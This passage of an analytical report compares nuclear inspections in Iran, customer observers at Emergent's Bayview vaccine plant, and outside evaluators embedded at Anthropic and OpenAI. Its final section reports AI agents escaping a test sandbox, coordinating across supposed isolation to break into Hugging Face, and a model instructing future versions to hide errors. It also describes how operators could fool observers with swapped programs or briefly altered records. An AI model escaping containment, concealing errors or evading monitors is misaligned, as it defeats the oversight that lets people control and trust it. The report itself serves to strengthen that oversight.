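Twelve weeks later the cameras were still in storage. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2022) states that the agency had "no information on the inventory of rotor tubes, bellows and rotor assemblies". The agency could not confirm whether spare centrifuges were still in storage, or to what extent Iran was making rotors from carbon fibre that inspectors had never monitored. By 2025 it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and ore concentrate, and the IAEA's *Verification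 and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity.

Putting the cameras back could not solve this because a camera records only what happens after someone switches it on. If workshops can make R rotors a month and the gap lasts T months, the number that may have left unseen is at most:

R × T

If R is 100, again an invented figure, at most about 90 rotors could be missing after four weeks, too few for one 166-machine cascade. After three years the limit is 3,600, enough for 21 cascades. New cameras stop this limit from growing but don't lower it.

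By the same formula, the longest gap observers can tolerate is the number of undeclared items they can accept divided by R. An AI-run factory that made 1,000 rotors a month could make enough to fill a cascade in five days. Observers there would have to respond to a camera failure in much less than the agency's three to four weeks.

### Rebuilding the baseline

According to the September 2022 report, Iran would have to give the agency all its production records for the missing period, and inspectors would have to test whether the records were consistent. The agency would also need the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022, and would have to establish that nobody had altered or lost any. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) calls this an enormous task, with about a year and a half of footage to sift. Inspectors would also need more access,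 including visits under the additional protocol.

The agency warned that even if Iran did all this, "considerable challenges would remain" in reconciling Iran's stock of centrifuges with the stock before February 2021. Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but to check that Iran has shown them all, they need to know how many rotors the workshops made. For rotors made after June 2022, they would have to take that number mainly from Iran's own records.

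Other evidence could reduce the uncertainty. Suppliers might know how much carbon fibre they sold, and workshop staff might remember how many shifts they worked. An AI-run facility would have no such staff, so it would probably be even harder to work out what it produced while monitoring was interrupted.

Where the recordings are kept also matters. In June 2022 inspectors stored the cameras and data from the Tehran Research Centre and two Esfahan workshops on site, under agency seals. In June 2025 air strikes hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop at Esfahan, and it is unclear whether the recordings survived. A seal cannot stop recordings from being destroyed or an owner from refusing access. Before monitoring begins, observers should therefore try to get the owner to agree that a copy will be stored outside its control, perhaps encrypted so that neither side can read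 it alone.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the inspectors' withdrawal

Until June 2025 the agency still knew a lot about Iran's uranium. Its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had counted 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges in the declared plants, but did not know how many more Iran had elsewhere.

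On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. That day Iran told the agency it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to examine it the next day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, so the visit never took place. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

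The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the strikes began, and it had verified all but eight kilograms of that. ThePrint notes that this would be enough in principle for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Most of the enrichment work is already done at 60%, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. The missing rotor records therefore became more serious once inspectors also lost track of the uranium.

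The strikes destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). That figure excludes any centrifuges Iran had never installed, which the IAEA had been unable to count since 2021. If inspectors can reach the wreckage, they might still learn something from it, as they did from the remains of Iraq's missiles.

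### Later agreements and their fate

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Inspectors returned, but by November they had seen only some of the 13 facilities that the strikes had not hit and none of the seven damaged ones that had held nuclear material. On 20 November the board demanded information about the uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

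In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

Another attempt failed that summer, according to Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published the agency's November report in Persian. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran might dilute its enriched uranium on site under the agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Eleven days later Iran's deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

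By November 2026 the only declared site open to inspectors was the Bushehr nuclear power plant. That autumn they checked its stock of nuclear material and prepared to verify spent fuel before Iran moves it to dry storage. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This does not mean that the agency has evidence of a weapons programme.

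The agency does not know how much enriched uranium Iran now has, where it is, or how many centrifuges remain. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, 17 months after Iran declared it. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, but that satellites could not replace access on the ground (dpa-AFX, *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Satellites are least useful for the sites that matter most here, because those are in tunnels and hidden from above.

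### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It repeated the argument in a letter of 3 November, citing Trump's public threats against its nuclear sites. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim for the aggressor's acts, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

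Iran also objects to what inspectors might do with their knowledge. In November 2026 the US State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information, The Business Times reported. UNSCOM's history in Iraq makes this worry reasonable. The trade-off between transparency and security is also harsher for an owner who expects air strikes than it was at Votkinsk, because an attacker could use a truthful report on where the 60% uranium is stored to choose targets.

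The agency answers that nothing allows Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement, and that Iran has not provided even the required reports on its damaged sites. Iran's case is much weaker for undamaged facilities at known locations. For example, inspectors repeatedly announced visits to the Tehran Research Reactor in 2026 but could not get in. Bushehr also weakens Iran's case, because Iran reported four attacks on that site in March and April and still let inspectors work there at the beginning of June.

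## The Bayview vaccine plant and the customers' staff on its site

A drug company that has its product made in someone else's factory often sends its own employees to watch. Such an employee is called a "person in plant" and does much of what an observer would do at an AI-run facility, but works for a company that needs the product.

Customers' staff at Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore noticed a good deal but could do little about it. In 2020 and 2021 the plant made drug substance, the bulk active ingredient, for the Covid-19 vaccines of Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Much of its output was unusable, and the plant's own staff apparently hid a sign of this from visiting government inspectors. Nobody suspected the plant of making anything undeclared.

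### What a person in plant does

In technology transfer, a company hands its manufacturing process to a contract manufacturer. The work includes passing on process documents and test methods, and checking that the new site's materials and equipment are suitable. According to Drug Discovery News, this takes months before the first proper batch. Handover at an AI-run facility is similar, because a new operator takes over a process that others designed. The customer's staff also know how the process should look, whereas few arms inspectors knew this about the plants they visited.

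A new plant usually begins with engineering batches, which are trial runs whose product no patient will receive. The person in plant watches these and the first commercial batches, when the operators are still learning. She also follows up on deviations from the written process, and can compare what she saw with the batch record, the log of how each batch was made.

The FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) gives a hypothetical example of why watching the process matters. A plant adds reclaimed powder to a drug, but its batch records omit the step. An auditor who read only the records might find nothing wrong, whereas someone on the factory floor could see the powder being added. Watching matters even more where an AI operator writes the batch records.

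The customer's rights normally come from a quality agreement. This contract sets out each company's responsibilities under good manufacturing practice, the legal minimum standards for making drugs. The FDA recommends that the agreement cover audits, the reporting of deviations and access for the customer's personnel "when appropriate". These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA does not require a customer to keep anyone at the plant. But the customer's quality unit is legally responsible for approving or rejecting the product, and no agreement can transfer that duty.

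Access can therefore vary a lot. According to Bioprocess Online's *Beyond The FDA Guidance*, most quality agreement templates provide for a person in plant, but many don't specify where that person may go, and some companies offer little more than a viewing window.

At Bayview, AstraZeneca and Emergent's *Master Services Agreement* (2020) limited the number of auditors and the length of each audit. Emergent had to agree to the dates in advance, and it owned any audit report, although AstraZeneca could read it. Auditors could not enter an area while Emergent was working there for another customer. A separate quality agreement took precedence on quality matters and could have allowed more access. Still, the rule about other customers is a serious weakness at a plant where one customer's product can contaminate another's.

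### Warnings before production began

At the end of 2019 Bayview had about 100 employees and was not yet licensed. The government chose it anyway because few American plants could make vaccines on this scale. Emergent's chief executive, Robert Kramer, told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis in *Examining Emergent BioSolutions' Failure to Protect Public Health and Public Funds* (2021) that technology transfer normally takes one to two years. Emergent had months to do it for two vaccines at once.

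*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, gives the fullest account of what followed. Staff wrote it for two Democratic committee chairs, and it openly criticizes the Trump administration, but most of its important claims rest on the companies' emails and letters.

On 1 April 2020 BARDA, the federal agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs, found "failure of quality systems" at Bayview. The FDA inspected the plant later that month. It found untrained employees and poor separation between areas, and criticised Emergent for not preventing staff from deleting or manipulating electronic data, according to Endpoints News' *FDA inspection of Emergent’s Baltimore site in 2020 raises new questions*. The government still awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May.

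Both customers audited the plant in June. AstraZeneca found faults in its document control, contamination control and computer systems, and Johnson & Johnson found its strategy for controlling virus contamination deficient. Both accepted Emergent's plans to fix the problems. Also in June, Emergent's head of manufacturing, Sean Kirk, wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement". A month later he assured AstraZeneca that Bayview had the right quality systems and a capable workforce.

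BARDA audited the plant again that summer and made three "critical" observations, one about audit trails and electronic records. Emergent began making commercial batches for AstraZeneca in late July, before it had fixed all the deficiencies. These audits found the right weaknesses months before the worst failure, so missing information explains only part of what went wrong at Bayview.

### When the customers' staff were there

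The emails and letters in the congressional report give a rough timeline of the customers' checks.

| Date | Customers' staff | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Auditors from both companies | They found deficiencies and accepted Emergent's plans to fix them |
| October 2020 | Johnson & Johnson reviewers | They found mould, floor damage and overcrowded equipment less than two weeks before production was due |
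| November–December 2020 | AstraZeneca teams | They helped look for the source of microbial contamination |
| Early February 2021 | Johnson & Johnson quality staff | They asked several times to come, and Emergent refused |
| April 2021 | Johnson & Johnson persons in plant | They reported repeated hygiene failures on the factory floor |

The AstraZeneca teams came after microbes had ruined seven batches in October and November. Emergent had acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to deal with the problem. The teams concluded that poor cleaning had contributed to the contamination. AstraZeneca's chief microbiologist saw one person without a hair net and another sitting on the floor. An Emergent executive separately complained about rubbish piling up in the hall outside the production suites.

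The congressional report documents no resident customer staff before March 2021. The AstraZeneca teams came closest, but they were there to solve a specific problem. Kramer told the May 2021 hearing that Johnson & Johnson had been "onsite with us throughout the pandemic". This may be true of technical staff, but Emergent had turned away Johnson & Johnson's quality staff in February. The site's head of quality told them she would prefer not to "add additional folks at this time", because Emergent's own leaders were walking through the plant daily.

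### The hold tags

Johnson & Johnson's staff had wanted to come before an FDA visit the following week. On 11 February, the last day of that visit, Emergent employees removed yellow tags from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's drug substance about an hour before the inspectors toured the area. The tags marked a possible quality problem. Employees put them back by the end of the evening.

An outside consultant hired by Emergent described this in an email four days later and concluded that the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. That is an inference about motive, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for removing the tags only for the tour. Several of Emergent's senior quality and manufacturing managers knew about the removal.

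Emergent denies that it deliberately deceived regulators or its customers, ABC News reported. A spokesman said that regulators had visited its facilities dozens of times, and that Emergent had sometimes invited the FDA to Bayview when no inspection was due. But an owner who invites inspectors can prepare for them, so the invited visits are weak evidence against the claim about the tags.

The concealment hid a particular problem from people who saw the containers only once, but the FDA inspectors still found that the plant fell short of good manufacturing practice. The consultant could tell that something was wrong because he or she knew about the tags before and after the tour.

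At an AI-run facility, the equivalent of a yellow tag might be a database entry. The operator could change it for an hour without anyone going near the container. An observer could guard against this by receiving a copy of every status change as it happens and storing it outside the operator's control. At such a site, the FDA's and BARDA's complaints about electronic records would matter more than the complaints about hair nets.

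### How one vaccine got into the other

On 5 March 2021 a test on a batch made in February gave an abnormal result. Further testing showed that Johnson & Johnson's drug substance contained the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine. Kramer said that material for the Johnson & Johnson batch had been near waste from the AstraZeneca suite. A Johnson & Johnson representative blamed Emergent's staff for failing to decontaminate and dispose of waste properly.

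The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis credits Johnson & Johnson with finding the problem, while Kramer credited Emergent's quality control. Either way, a laboratory test caught it after the batch had been made, and Kramer said none of the material left Emergent's control. Emergent told AstraZeneca and the government on 26 March, three weeks after the first abnormal result. When BARDA sent questions a few days later, an Emergent executive suggested a reply that put off answering until the investigation was over.

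The FDA inspected the plant from 12 to 20 April, and its *Inspectional Observations* (2021) states that there was "no assurance that other batches have not been subject to cross-contamination". CPHI Online's *FDA inspection report slams Emergent for quality and cleanliness breaches* reports that Emergent had done no extra cleaning after the mix-up and had not properly reviewed staff movements as a possible cause. According to PharmTech's *Emergent BioSolutions Hit with FDA Form 483*, the inspectors made nine observations, including inadequate written procedures and poor training.

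In its written reply to the inspection, Emergent BioSolutions said that it had worked openly with the FDA and Johnson & Johnson, and that difficulties were inevitable when scaling up so fast. Kramer apologised to Congress for "the failure of our controls". The pace probably explains many of the early losses, but not why deficiencies that several audits had identified were still there nine months later.

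### What daily presence adds

By mid-April the government had asked Johnson & Johnson to take charge of production at Bayview and had ended AstraZeneca's production there. Johnson & Johnson's persons in plant were already reporting problems. On 6 April one of them twice saw workers enter an airlock from the warehouse and cross the line that separated it from the cleaner area. The observer raised the alarm, and staff cleaned and disinfected the area, but someone then crossed the line again.

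The persons in plant also reported that workers did not know which bins could go where or how to disinfect items, that cleaning supplies were missing, and that supervision on the floor was poor. These failures closely resemble those used to explain the February mix-up. Someone with the same access in February might well have seen them, though it is impossible to say whether that would have saved the batch.

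The formula for random checks shows why a resident is more likely than a visitor to be there when something goes wrong. Suppose workers take a bin along the wrong route on one working day in 20, an invented figure. A visitor who stays three days has a 14% chance of being there on such a day, while a resident has a 95% chance over 60 working days. If workers do this half as often during an announced visit, the visitor's chance falls to about 7%.

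Robots might change these odds. A robot with a wrong route in its program would probably take it every time, so even a short visit could reveal the error. But an operator could load a different program for the visit, and no workers would have to remember to act differently. A resident would make this much harder, because the operator would have to keep running the substitute program indefinitely.

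She would still need access to more than her own company's work. The contamination at Bayview spread from one customer's work to another's, and an observer who could follow only her own company's product might never have seen the waste that caused it. Observers at an AI-run facility should therefore try to get access to shared corridors, storage areas and waste routes, even if the owner covers the equipment nearby.

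### The doses lost

At the May 2021 hearing, Kramer put the loss from the March incident at one batch, or about 15 million doses. He also mentioned lost AstraZeneca batches but could not give a number. The congressional investigation later found a much larger total:

- About 240 million doses from batches that Emergent made before production stopped in April 2021 were rejected or abandoned. They included 13 of the 24 Johnson & Johnson batches.
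- Another 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired while they waited for clearance.
- After production resumed in August 2021, Johnson & Johnson rejected or abandoned six new batches, worth 90 million doses.
- The remaining 135 million doses from that period also had to be destroyed, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

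The total is 525 million. By comparison, the FDA eventually cleared about 180 million doses made before the pause, after tests showed that they were safe.

The losses after August 2021 suggest that resident observers may not be enough to fix a plant. Kramer had told Congress in May that Johnson & Johnson was providing "24/7 oversight of all production areas". If that oversight continued after the restart, the plant made 15 batches under constant supervision and none was usable, though the supervision may have helped Johnson & Johnson catch bad batches.

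The FDA provided little backup. Its visit in July 2021 was limited because the plant was idle. Inspectors can check pipes and tanks in an idle plant, as inspectors did at Rokkasho, but they cannot see how people move waste during production. The FDA postponed a full inspection planned for October and had not returned by May 2022.

### Observers who need the product

A customer has good reasons to be strict. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches it could not use, and either company would have suffered badly if a contaminated vaccine had reached patients. In November 2020 AstraZeneca gave up four batches to leave Emergent time to change the production area.

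But a customer also wants its product soon. That same month, Johnson & Johnson's senior executives agreed to "move forward" at Bayview, although their compliance director had warned of Emergent's limited experience. They were not necessarily reckless, since thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day and a delay could also do harm. Still, people who wanted the vaccine decided how much risk to accept, and the staff who saw the mould worked for them. BioProcess International's *Effective Management of Contract Organizations* notes that business needs and the practicalities of releasing each lot can strain the relationship between a customer and its contractor.

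The government was in a similar position. The FDA had no financial interest in Emergent, but it was part of a government that urgently needed vaccines. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, told congressional staff that the agency had given Emergent some leniency in February 2021, even though the plant still did not comply with the rules. Separate funding is therefore not enough to make an overseer independent, and this is also an issue for the evaluators inside AI companies.

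Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca could reject batches, and often did. Their staff on the floor could report a problem and ask for cleaning, but it was the government that halted production in April 2021 and stopped paying Emergent. It cancelled the contract that November. At an AI-run facility, an observer who finds a serious problem would need the right to stop production, or quick access to someone who has that right and is not waiting for the product.

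## Outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, six researchers from an outside non-profit have worked inside Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Their staff are embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. They do a similar job to the customers' staff at Bayview, who are waiting for a delivery, but they are there to judge whether the product is safe.

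These companies are closer to an AI-run facility than Bayview or Rokkasho are in one respect, because AI does a growing part of the work of making their AI. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and its own models made the ratings behind the 26%.

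People still supervise the work at both companies, so evaluators can interview them, if the company allows it.

### How the evaluators got inside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also showed it non-public evidence about the risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but otherwise had no editorial control over it.

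In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated on site. The two groups also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, in which one researcher from each tested the company's internal monitoring.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea and promised outsiders "employee-like access" there too. Less than a week later Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this access should let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and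 speak directly to employees.

Anthropic gave the METR team its access on 15 October. OpenAI, by then under pressure, signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that week, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Apollo's assessment lasts four months, so it would run until mid-March 2027 even if it began at once. As of December 2026, the arrangements at OpenAI are therefore too new to judge by their results, and their terms are the best available evidence of what the evaluators could find.

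### What the evaluators may examine and publish

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Limits on time or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Anthropic cannot block publication but may redact narrow categories |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Access "comparable to an employee's" | The details were still unsettled in September |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, training data and logs, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Four months; OpenAI may redact supporting evidence |
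| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

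METR has the best terms at Anthropic. Employees may talk to its team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

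But METR is the only evaluator at this level. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Mid-level evaluators get less information than METR but can publish without permission. Groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. This presumably applies to Faculty, at least at first.

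METR has much less freedom at OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run, but other runs are outside the scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. As in arms inspection, METR can check the declared run thoroughly and still learn nothing about the next one.

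The Anthropic terms and Apollo's agreement both let evaluators discuss what the company withheld, which is an improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report from that pilot, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose any redactions. If evaluators can't say what was withheld, readers may assume the evaluators examined material they were never allowed to see and found no problems in it.

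### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research specialises in detecting AI deception. It is sending six people to OpenAI to examine "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it under human control. The newsletter thezvi, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards.
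2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

To test the claim about training, Apollo can see relevant code and data, what the model wrote during training and which answers earned a reward. It can also question checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. If hiding a mistake repeatedly earned a higher reward than admitting it, training would have encouraged concealment, whether or not anyone intended that. The concern is realistic, since OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

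The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish, for the same reason that undeclared production is hard to rule out. The value of clean logs depends on the claim about detectability, because finding no traces of subversive reasoning is good evidence only if such reasoning would probably leave some. It would therefore make sense for Apollo to spend much of its four months on detectability, even though the other claims sound more dramatic.

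Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence. It has agreed not to do either merely because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is difficult to enforce because outsiders cannot tell whether redacted material is a real trade secret or an embarrassing log.

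A more unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable basis, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal something unrelated to safety. An evaluator can also use a conversation as a lead and look for a log that confirms it. In Iraq, however, inspectors learned a lot from scientists who contradicted the official account, sometimes on points for which no document survived. Under Apollo's rule, inspectors could not publish such testimony unless the owner confirmed it.

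OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo may suggest names. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to disclose something quietly would therefore have good reason not to approach the team.

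### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the programme as a first step and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

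Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It argues that OpenAI should not have the final say over much of what evaluators investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises are public.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors some of the most sensitive tools and models its own researchers use.

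Both accounts can be right. Apollo's access to training records may well be deep, and few outsiders have had comparable access. But an assessor limited to a fixed list of models, dates and people cannot follow a suspicion from one team to another, as an employee usually can. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised in September.

The dispute is sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR report about Hugging Face. The stated reason was apparently improper sharing of information while working with outsiders on safety. All three say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more.

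A company has the right to fire people who leak its secrets, and Mowshowitz leaves open whether OpenAI was justified in doing so. Even if it was, the timing will probably make other employees more cautious with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating precisely what staff may tell evaluators without asking first, as Anthropic has done for METR.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

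Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently changed its position for some evaluators, a week before it announced METR's terms.

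Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who has seen how one of them trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. The parties have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two companies seems fairly harmless, although it ties up scarce experts. Having employees watch is riskier, because staff may not speak frankly to evaluators with a minder in the room.

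A list of forbidden topics cannot fully solve the problem, because the same facts may matter for both competition and safety. For example, a company's method of rewarding its models is a valuable secret, but Apollo needs to know it to test whether training encouraged subversion. A similar conflict arose at Votkinsk over X-ray images, but the two sides there needed only the length and diameter of one missile stage. Nobody has yet found a measurement that narrow to show whether a model is safe.

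A company can also influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, the edits had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, makes the general point that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". This will remain true as long as a company can decline to invite the same evaluators again.

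### Who pays and who has ties to whom

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It is less clear who pays for Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire's work at OpenAI.

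In September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence: AI companies should neither own nor govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture has trouble meeting the condition on other business because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge may help in testing safeguards, but it does not answer the objection to their other business.

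Goodfire is also a doubtful case. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Goodfire's work could improve OpenAI's models considerably without the public learning much about them.

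David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding policy addresses the concern that companies pay it, but not the concern that evaluators and developers know each other socially or share the same outlook. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who can evaluate new models have often worked with those who build them. Apollo Research's published norms require staff with a financial interest in a company to stay out of its evaluation. Friendships are harder to identify than financial interests, so having several evaluators with different ties is probably more useful than looking for one with no ties.

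### What access has revealed

The Hugging Face investigation is the best example of a finding that outsiders could not have made. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in. METR found from OpenAI's internal transcripts that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, a motive no outside observer could have inferred from the damage.

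OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators, but it grew to six days over three visits. The investigators noticed gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have based their report on a seriously incomplete record.

In the summer pilot at OpenAI, two researchers found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, which protected the company's secrets without preventing useful results.

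METR has published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on the risks of automated research and development (5 November). METR had also reviewed earlier risk reports before it had employee-level access, so the new reviews may not be a result of that access.

Evaluators also need time to read what they can see. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face case. To cover 70,000 messages and files in that time, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day, or about eight a minute over an eight-hour day. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

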